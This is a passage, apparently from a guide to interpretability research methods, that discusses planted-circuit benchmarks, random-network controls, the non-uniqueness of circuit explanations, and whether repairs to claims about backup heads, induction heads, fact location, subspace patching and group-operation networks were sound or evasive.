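Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such networks in *InterpBench*. They based 85 of them on short programs that a tool called Tracr can compile directly into a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 small. The last one uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Unlike ordinary networks, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations, so Gupta and colleagues used each program as a template for training a more realistic network.

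They assigned each part of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they patched in activations from other inputs. Patching an assigned component had to change the output as the corresponding change in the program would, and patching any other component had to leave the output correct. When they omitted the second requirement, as an earlier method had done, components outside the planted circuit affected the output.

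A researcher could run a complete causal test on networks like these, testing each network's true explanation and several false ones. The share of true explanations that fail estimates the 0.05 in the head 8.3 example, and the share of false ones that fail estimates the 0.9.

Gupta and colleagues compared automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of their networks. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). This suggests that some of the earlier uncertainty came from not knowing the correct circuits.

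Planted circuits can't show that a method works on a large natural network, because the networks they are planted in are very small and perform one task each, while a language model performs many at once. Sober recounts that Galileo checked his telescope on ships' flags and distant inscriptions, where he could find out whether it was right, before pointing it at Jupiter. People at the time had similar reason to wonder whether a telescope that worked at a few miles would work at that distance.

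These networks are also poorly suited to studying compensation. Training penalised a network when patching an assigned component did not have the intended effect, as would happen if a backup head compensated for the patch. A test's error rate on these networks therefore excludes errors caused by backup heads.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. That seems too strong. They found that their networks had unusually small gradients (which measure how the output responds to slight changes inside the network), possibly because of the training, and suggest this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Such a method might do better on an ordinary network.

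### Random networks

Besides testing whether a method finds a planted circuit, researchers can test whether it reports a circuit where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which showed significant activity. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for how many would appear significant by chance.

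*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from interpretability. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders recover interpretable-looking features from transformers with random weights. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods for matching an algorithm's steps to a network's internal states can, in general, produce explanations for random networks too.

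The proposed control is to give the network new random weights, apply the same method and compare the scores. Repeating this with several random networks gives a p-value:

> p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach the usual 5 percent level.

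Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model, with classifiers that predicted from its activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random networks at any layer. When the classifiers had to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. Because the test used only 20 random networks, the failures are weak evidence that training made no difference, but they do show that doing better than guessing was the wrong standard.

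Those experiments concerned classifiers, but the same comparison is possible for circuits. A random network maps inputs to outputs arbitrarily, and a search may find a small set of components that reproduces the mapping. If this happens often, a high faithfulness score for a trained network is weak evidence for the circuit.

A random-network control mainly helps us judge how strongly a pass supports the claim. Suppose the test of head 8.3 is sound and a true claim passes 95 percent of the time. If false claims pass 10 percent of the time, a pass favours the claim by 9.5 to 1. If random networks showed that false claims pass half the time, a pass would favour it by only 1.9 to 1. The control can't measure how often the test rejects true explanations, so we can't use it to answer a defender who says the test was too harsh.

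Méloux and colleagues also admit that beating random networks is a very low bar. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, including the meanings of words, so a trained network could score better for reasons unrelated to the claimed circuit. A stricter test randomises only part of the network. In one of their experiments, they kept the trained word representations and randomised the layers above them, which shows what those layers add.

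### Changing one choice at a time

When a test fails, the researcher can repeat it, changing only the ablation, metric or dataset, to see whether the failure depended on that choice.

Gupta and colleagues trained networks to contain planted circuits by patching in activations from other inputs. When they ablated components by replacing their activations with averages, only the planted components affected the output. When they used zeros, other components affected it too. They say the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but also that the result fits the widespread view that zero ablation is unreliable. So they could not be sure whether the circuit or the test was at fault, even though they had built the networks to contain known circuits.

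The two results may be compatible. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes even the part that is the same for every input, while replacing it with its average keeps that part, as in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. The planted circuits were trained in a way that allowed the other components to make such constant contributions.

Changing one choice shows that the result depends on it but not which option is right. With seven choices and two options for each, changing them one at a time also covers only 8 of the 128 possible combinations. A test might go wrong only when a particular metric is used with a particular dataset, and those eight may not include that pair.

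Agreement between methods has limits as evidence. Dethier notes that many philosophers put little weight on a result that follows from several incompatible assumptions, because at most one of the assumptions can be true. This objection is much weaker if we treat assumptions as tools, since several imperfect tools can all be reliable enough. But the methods may share a flaw, such as using test sentences in which the subject is always the first noun.

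### When several explanations pass every test

Even if all these controls succeed and the explanation passes, other explanations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and give 1 if either holds.

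The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe what each neuron does in terms of simple logical operations such as AND and OR. They found 536 consistent descriptions per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 0.75. This choice also affects how we can describe the neurons that take its output as input, so the number of possible descriptions multiplies.

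The second search went in the opposite direction, starting from the two algorithms described above and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. Neurons passed the causal test if patching them changed the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's output. Both algorithms got perfect scores, in a total of 159 different placements.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one description, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement.

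A defender of circuit research can't easily blame these results on the usual assumptions. Every explanation counted had a perfect score, so the threshold was not too lenient, and the task has only four basic inputs, so there was little room for an unrepresentative dataset. But the counts exaggerate the number of competing explanations. In another network, four formulas for XOR had perfect placements. Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's two states is labeled 1, which is arguably one explanation in two notations. The 45,543 descriptions only had to fit the neurons' observed activations. Nobody tested each of them by intervention, and causal tests of the individual roles might have eliminated many. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they describe different computations and both passed the causal test.

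It is unclear how far this extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

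In the Bayesian calculation, explanations that predict the same results have a likelihood ratio of 1. No control can change this, because the ratio would still be 1 even if A were certain. Only a test for which the explanations predict different results can separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Another option is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it justify leaving out each component it doesn't mention.

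Researchers could also decide that they don't need a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict what happens when head 8.3 is patched can use any account that predicts it correctly, but this is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the model chooses its verbs. Many papers are written as if their explanation were the only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that even the IOI paper, despite its careful subtitle, refers to discovering "the circuit".

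## Telling a sound repair from an evasion: five disputed cases

Researchers can use a likelihood ratio to judge how far a failed test should lower their confidence in the original claim. But they usually respond to a failed test by adding a component, narrowing the scope or rejecting the method, and the changed claim then fits the result. Some of these changes are discoveries and some are excuses, and the two can be hard to tell apart when first proposed.

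### Four questions to ask of a repair

Popper accepted that anyone can rescue a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory after the fact. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he allowed new assumptions only if they make the theory easier to refute. A change that saves the theory but makes no other testable prediction is ad hoc.

Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, applied a similar standard to a whole series of theories. Scientists protect a central idea and keep adjusting the assumptions around it. He called the series progressive if each version predicts something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each version only explains facts that other people have already found.

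For a circuit explanation, these standards come down to four questions:

- Does the changed claim predict anything that the old one did not?
- Can someone check that prediction without relying on the original experiment?
- Has anyone checked it, and did it hold?
- Does the changed claim still rule out as much as the old one?

The proposal of an eighth planet to save Newton's theory passes all four tests, since anyone with a good telescope could look for Neptune without measuring Uranus again. The planet that Leverrier proposed to explain Mercury's orbit fails only the third. His proposal turned out to be wrong, but it was a respectable repair rather than an evasion.

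Elie Zahar (1973) argued in *Why Did Einstein's Programme Supersede Lorentz's?* that a fact people already knew can still count as new evidence for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory. The reverse matters more for circuits. If a researcher picks attention heads because they have a large effect in some experiment, that effect is not evidence for the explanation that includes them.

The main objection is that these verdicts come only in hindsight, as Popper's own example shows. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. FitzGerald and Lorentz saved the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion. Popper called this hypothesis ad hoc, but Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that on its own it predicted an effect that a modified apparatus could measure and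 that Kennedy and Thorndike had looked for in 1932. Popper conceded the point.

Lakatos gave a case in which the excuse was correct. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's is about 35.5. For most of a century, Prout's defenders blamed impure samples and looked increasingly foolish. Physicists then found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights near 35 and 37, so the samples had been impure in a way that no chemist could have detected.

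Paul Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's rules have no force, because if a scientist may wait for a degenerating programme to recover, nobody can say when to stop waiting. Lakatos answered that people may stay with such a programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. That seems enough for practical purposes, because a verdict on a repair describes its record up to some date, and a reader can use that verdict to decide how much to rely on the claim now.

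### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

After identifying the three Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once to check whether they had missed any. If those heads did the copying, GPT-2 small should have lost most of its preference for the right name, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

The researchers searched the ablated model for heads that now wrote the name to the output, and added the eight with the largest effect as Backup Name Mover Heads. They could have blamed the ablation or the prompts instead. Only four of the eight heads closely resemble the originals. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, one copies the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do after the ablation rather than a shared mechanism, so it is close to a filler term.

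The experimenters had selected the eight heads for their effect after the removal, so the repair needed other evidence. If these heads make up for the missing ones, then the removal should hurt performance when the eight are prevented from reacting to it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* ran this test. On its prompts, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the runs varied so much that the true figure could be zero. The backups' reaction was also specific to the Name Movers. When the experimenters removed other sets of three heads, with comparable damage, the same method no longer picked out the backups.

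The repair also suggested that compensation might occur in other models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they removed a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more to the answer's logit, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the model's top answer but reduced it less once an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer.

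Their result counts against a different part of the original account. Wang and colleagues had guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues write that they disprove the hypothesis, which is right if it was meant as a general explanation, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

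Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount it adds directly to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, something else has made up the other 0.3.

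They found such compensation in several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head it could be near zero on one token and exceed the original effect on another. They also found that some of it is arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else grows. If S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it:

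> change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head added 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP did anything different. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the number as precise. They suspect that other compensation may also be a side effect of pushing the network out of distribution.

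LayerNorm can't explain much of the IOI case. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the divisor at its normal value, the backups kept about 80 percent of their increase in importance. But Rushing and Nanda question the name "backup" because these heads also move names in other text, where nobody has removed anything. The heads also start moving names in IOI sentences if an experimenter gives them the input that the Name Movers normally receive. Perhaps both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the Name Movers, which come earlier, usually deal with it first.

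A newer account disputes that anything takes over at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a compensating component pushes against an earlier one all the time, in proportion to the earlier one's signal. An ablation removes the signal, and the push relaxes. They write a component's contribution E as

> E = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in a normal run, −1 when the signal takes its value from a paired input with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between the two. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight.

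On the first account, a reserve that activates only after a failure, the response should stay flat and then bend upwards, while on the second, a counterweight, it should follow a straight line. On true-or-false questions in four newer models, lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 (where 1 is perfect). In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven had a negative γ.

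This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. It is weaker evidence that the backups oppose the Name Movers in normal runs. Any head that contributes more as the signal weakens has a negative γ, even if it also helps in normal runs. By the measure in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which counts only direct contributions, the backups as a group already favoured the right name before the removal.

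Components do oppose each other in ordinary runs of some models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*). GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so the finding doesn't explain the IOI backups. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the exceptions, which is nearly the opposite of the role Wang and colleagues proposed for it.

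Adding the backup heads was a sound repair because it named eight heads and implied an experiment whose result could have counted against it. We don't yet know why the heads respond. Even with the backups included, the circuit still failed its hardest completeness test.

The general idea of compensation is easier to abuse. A researcher whose ablation finds nothing can now cite several papers and say that other heads probably compensated. Those papers don't justify assuming compensation in a new case, because the amount varies so much across heads and tokens. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from it. A researcher who blames compensation should hold the later components at their normal outputs and check whether the missing effect appears.

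### Causal scrubbing and the induction hypothesis

In the case of induction heads, nobody blamed the test. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher first writes down which activations matter and what information each one carries, then replaces each of these with its value from another input for which that information is the same. For instance, if head 8.3 carries only whether the subject is singular or plural, its output on "The keys to the cabinet" should be interchangeable with its output on "The dogs near the gate". The remaining activations get values from random inputs.

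If the explanation is right, the model should predict text about as well as before. The score compares its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, with the loss of a baseline in which the components under study carry no information about the input:

> score = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100

The group applied this to the induction heads of a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada". On the usual account, a head in the first layer has added to the "Lovelace" position the information that "Ada" came before it. The induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "Lovelace" and copy it, so the model predicts "Lovelace" next.

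This hypothesis scored about 35 percent. The group then revised it to let the induction heads use information from more paths through the first layer and from several nearby positions, not only the previous token. The revised hypothesis scored close to 90 percent.

The higher score is weaker evidence for the revised hypothesis than it seems, because each revision left more of the original activations in place, which usually raises the score whether or not the revision is true. An explanation that permits no replacements scores 100 percent, as does a circuit that contains the whole network. The revised hypothesis is also less definite about what the extra paths carry, as the group acknowledged.

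Even so, it has two implications that could have turned out false, namely that distant positions matter little to the heads' matching and that the first layer could use nearly fixed attention patterns without much loss. It also suggests that induction heads may match two or three preceding tokens instead of one, which a researcher can check by measuring attention, without scrubbing. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang et al., 2024) reports heads of roughly this kind in other models, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the details for this one.

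A false explanation can also score well when the effects it omits cancel out. Suppose two heads each raise the right answer's logit by 2 and a third lowers it by 2. An explanation that mentions only one of the helpful heads correctly predicts a total of 2, even though it omits the other two heads. This could easily happen in practice, since the IOI circuit contains Name Movers, backups and heads that work against them.

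Comparing the model's outputs one by one instead of its average loss would not avoid this, because every output in the example would still match. That comparison catches explanations that get the right average through the wrong predictions, but it would require the explanation to account for noise in the outputs that nobody cares about. Removing the heads separately would expose the error, because according to the explanation two of them do nothing.

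The induction hypothesis was therefore changed openly and for a good reason, but it improved partly because it claimed less. The 90 percent is the score of the revised hypothesis, so it is a mistake to cite it as support for the simple story about two heads.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model recalls facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. They added the noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations at one layer and one token and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

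In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", restoring the middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject helped most in recovering the correct answer. The researchers concluded that MLPs in those layers recall facts about the subject. To test this, they wrote a new fact into the weights of a single middle-layer MLP, and the model gave the new answer, even to reworded prompts.

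Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it, as it should if the fact is stored there. They compared the tracing result for each fact with the success of edits at different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation was close to zero. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the edited layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

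They then tried other editing tasks, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped predict success in only one, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. That task is nearly the same as tracing. Even there, the tracing result explained only a few percent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

A supporter of the original claim can reply that locating a fact and overwriting it are different problems. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Tracing also shows where activations carry information about the subject, which may not be where the weights store the fact. Hase and colleagues take a similar view and do not claim that tracing gives false results.

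This reply is reasonable, but it undermines the successful edit as a test of the hypothesis, which is how Meng and colleagues had presented it. If editing can succeed almost anywhere, then success in the middle layers was never strong evidence that the fact is stored there. One cannot consistently count the successful edit in favour of the claim while dismissing the failed prediction as irrelevant. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the broader point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They found that, with well-chosen edits, editing randomly selected attention heads worked about as well as editing heads that a localisation method had picked.

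After the reply, the claim that middle MLPs store facts predicts less, so its defenders need to say what else follows from it. Guo, Syed and colleagues offer one possibility in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They located the components that look up a fact by studying how the model recalls it, rather than by looking for any component with a large effect on the output. Edits to those components held up better when someone asked for the fact in a different format. This revives the idea that knowing the mechanism helps with editing, but it doesn't vindicate causal tracing, because a different method of localisation produced the better edits.

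### Subspace patches that pass for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation of why edits work in unexpected places. It examines a kind of activation patching that changes an activation along only one direction, meaning one particular combination of its numbers. Researchers use this method when they suspect that a component carries several pieces of information and want to test one. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the model represents the information along that direction.

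A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take a network that receives a number x and returns it. It has three hidden neurons and one output:

> h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
>
> output = 2 × h2 + h3

Only h3 carries x to the output. Neuron h1 also contains x, but it has no effect on the output. Neuron h2 would affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch raises the sum h1 + h2 from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1. It therefore sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, which is 5.

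The patch has exactly the effect that the researcher predicted, but the direction contains nothing that the network uses. The patch takes information from h1, a neuron that the output ignores, and sends it through h2, a neuron that is normally silent. If the researcher removes h1 from the direction and patches h2 alone, the output doesn't change, because h2 is 0 in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used optimisation to find a direction in an MLP between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. Patching it changed which name the model preferred. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, most of the effect disappeared. A direction at the point where the S-Inhibition Heads write their output survived the same checks. They also showed that edits to single facts can work through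 the same kind of detour, which would help explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Here the experiment had succeeded, and critics argued that the method itself produced the result. The same four questions apply to their objection. It led to a new prediction, that the effect depends on the ignored part of the direction, and the prediction held. The objection also narrowed what a successful patch can show, but claims about directions can still be tested. A researcher can defend a direction by showing that it passes the additional check.

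In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that both sides would consider good. In a large network, the directions that later layers read rarely line up neatly with the directions that vary between inputs. A direction the model really uses may therefore also have a part that later layers ignore and a part that usually varies little between inputs. They also attributed the illusions in GPT-2 small to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

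The first argument shows that the check could reject some true explanations, so a failed check isn't decisive. It doesn't show that successful patches are safe, since the three-neuron example still stands. The second argument is itself a repair of the method, and it predicts that these misleading directions should become rare with better training data and stricter evaluation. Networks with planted directions, like those with planted circuits, could help settle how often each side is right.

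Researchers still describe the dispute in different ways. *Position* treats the illusions as an established failure of naive subspace patching and doesn't discuss the reply. Ahmad and colleagues cite both papers and call the claim contested, which seems fairer. Hardly anyone disputes that a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway, but researchers disagree about how often this happens and how to recognise it.

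### Two accounts of networks that compose permutations

Lan and colleagues argue for better auditing using two contradictory papers on small networks that learn group operations. A group is a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. The main example here is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to name the single rearrangement c that has the same result as doing both.

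Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. On this account, the network gives each possible answer c the score

> score(c) = trace(ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When c is the right answer, the three matrices cancel out and the trace of their product is at its largest. Chughtai and colleagues found these matrices in the trained weights and found that the formula matched much of the networks' output. They also supported the formula with ablations.

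In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth. Enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer, so the network finds it without multiplying matrices.

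They had good reason to doubt the earlier evidence, because any function that depends only on cosets can be written in terms of entries of the same matrices. A network that sorts rearrangements into cosets will therefore also seem to contain the matrices, and removing them will damage it. Finding the matrices showed which information the network used but not what it did with it. In the Bayesian calculation, much of the evidence had a likelihood ratio near 1.

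The matrix account still had two advantages. It applied in the same form to many groups, and it predicted which patterns should appear in the weights. The coset account described individual neurons in more detail, but neurons that only sorted cosets would not explain everything in the weights.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) combined the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. In their account, the weights contain a small set of vectors, and the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues permute these vectors in the same way that the group permutes its cosets. Each of the earlier papers had described part of this structure.

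Wu, Jaburi and colleagues kept this compromise from being vague by using their explanation to prove a guarantee about the network's accuracy. Saying only that "both are partly right" would have ruled out very little. For S5, one can test a network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A correct and compact explanation should allow a shortcut, which is to check that the weights have the claimed structure and then prove from it that the network must be accurate. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof will guarantee little or nothing.

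The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks trained on S5, in about a third of the time that testing every pair would take. Proofs built from either earlier explanation alone gave no useful guarantee. This check is demanding, and it doesn't depend on the ablations and correlations that had failed to settle the dispute.

It leaves more than half of the networks without a guarantee that strong. A weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is false, so those networks may work differently, or the proof may be too cautious for them. The task is also tiny. For a language model there is no complete list of inputs and right answers, so it is harder to say what such a proof should guarantee.

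### Verdicts on the five cases

The verdicts below describe the record as of October 2026.

| Dispute | What changed | New prediction that held | What the claim gave up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | The circuit gained eight heads | Holding the eight heads at their normal outputs makes the removal hurt more | The Name Movers are no longer indispensable | Sound repair, but dropout failed as the general cause |
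| Induction heads | The hypothesis allowed more paths and positions | Distant positions matter little, and related heads appear in other models | A definite account of what each path carries | Honest revision, partly achieved by claiming less |
| Location of facts | Editing stopped counting as a test of location | None from causal tracing, though another way of locating facts gave sturdier edits | The step from where a fact is to where to edit it | Evasion if the early edits still count as support |
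| Subspace patches | Critics blamed a passed test on dormant pathways | Removing the ignored part of the direction removes most of the effect | A successful patch no longer suffices as evidence | Sound objection of disputed scope |
| Group operations | A joint account replaced both rivals | Proofs of accuracy for many of the networks | Neither original account is complete | Sound repair, so far only for small networks |

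## Writing a circuit claim that a test can refute

In most of those disputes, people began arguing about what a result meant only after they knew the result. A researcher can settle much of this beforehand by writing the claim in seven steps:

1. Name the components and say what each one does.
2. Fix the behaviour and the sentences for the test.
3. Predict the size of the effect.
4. Name a rival explanation and a case where it predicts something different.
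5. List the assumptions behind the test, with a control for each.
6. Write the disconfirmation condition, the specific result that would lead the researcher to give up the claim.
7. Say which failures would count against the method instead.

The seven steps have to come before the test, but exploration can come before the steps. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by looking at what happened after an ablation, and they could hardly have written a claim about those heads beforehand. A researcher can try anything on one set of sentences, then write the claim and test it on sentences that nobody has looked at. A researcher who never runs the test can still publish the idea as untested.

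### Roles, sentences and rivals

The claim "Head 8.3 copies the subject's number to the last word before the verb" specifies what the head reads and where it writes. Causal scrubbing is a good check on such wording because it requires the researcher to state which inputs should give interchangeable activations, and nobody could do that for the claim "Head 8.3 is involved in agreement".

The researcher should choose test sentences for which the rival explanations predict different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a neuron that makes a Spanish translation masculine. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to either property. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors but not if it responds to men, and no sentence from that data can show which property it responds to.

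The explanation of head 8.3 has at least two rivals of this kind, since the head might copy the number of the nearest noun or the first noun rather than the subject. Two sentence patterns can separate all three explanations: "The keys to the cabinet still" and "Near the cabinet, the keys still", both followed by "are". Ending each pattern with "still" keeps the last word the same and places the subject earlier, so the head always has a number to copy from an earlier word. The researcher changes the number of one noun, runs the changed sentence, and patches the head's output from that run into a run on the original.

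| Noun whose number changes | Prediction if the head follows the subject | If it follows the nearest noun | If it follows the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet still" | Shift | No shift | Shift |
| "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet still" | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| "keys" in "Near the cabinet, the keys still" | Shift | Shift | No shift |
| "cabinet" in "Near the cabinet, the keys still" | No shift | No shift | Shift |

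### How large an effect to require

Let D be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The researcher can express the effect of a patch as a share of the change that rewriting the subject itself would cause:

> effect = mean(D before the patch − D after the patch) / mean(D with a plural subject − D with a singular subject)

Writing the formula down also settles whether to average or divide first, which made a large difference to the IOI circuit's score.

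Suppose the researcher requires an effect of at least 20 percent. The explanation itself gives no reason to choose 20 over 10 or 30. The best available guide is the size of the effect in the model's other heads. If 95 percent of them have an effect below 5 percent in a pilot on separate sentences, 20 percent is far outside the ordinary range. The exact figure is still a choice, but this does little harm as long as the researcher doesn't change it after seeing the result, since a reader who prefers another threshold can apply it to the published result.

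A threshold can also be too easy to pass, especially if it applies only to an average, which can hide large failures on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For the IOI circuit, the average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romance.

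This test was harsher than usual, because the replacement values could come from sentences about a different place and object. But another circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, did well on the same test. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

A claim about nearly all inputs needs a large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent inputs, there is a 95 percent probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The claim about head 8.3 needs fewer inputs because it concerns an average. If the effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across sentence pairs, 400 pairs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 points either way. To make sure that a few pairs don't produce the whole average,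 the researcher can also require that at least 80 percent of the pairs move in the predicted direction.

### Controls and permitted excuses

Of the seven assumptions behind a typical causal test, the researcher can check some and give up the right to blame others.

| Assumption | Control | Result that counts against the method |
|---|---|---|
| The patch leaves the network in a normal state | Patch from an unrelated sentence of the same pattern, with the same number for each noun | An average effect of 5 percent or more |
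| The metric tracks the verb, and the sentences require agreement | Change the subject's number in the text, without patching | D keeps its sign in more than 5 percent of pairs |
| The code is right | Patch a sentence into itself, then patch the entire last-layer activation at the last word from another sentence | Any effect in the self-patch, or a failure to reproduce the other sentence's output exactly |
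| Nothing compensates | Find later heads that write more of the original number after the patch, hold them at their normal outputs and repeat | The effect rises from below 20 percent to 20 percent or more |

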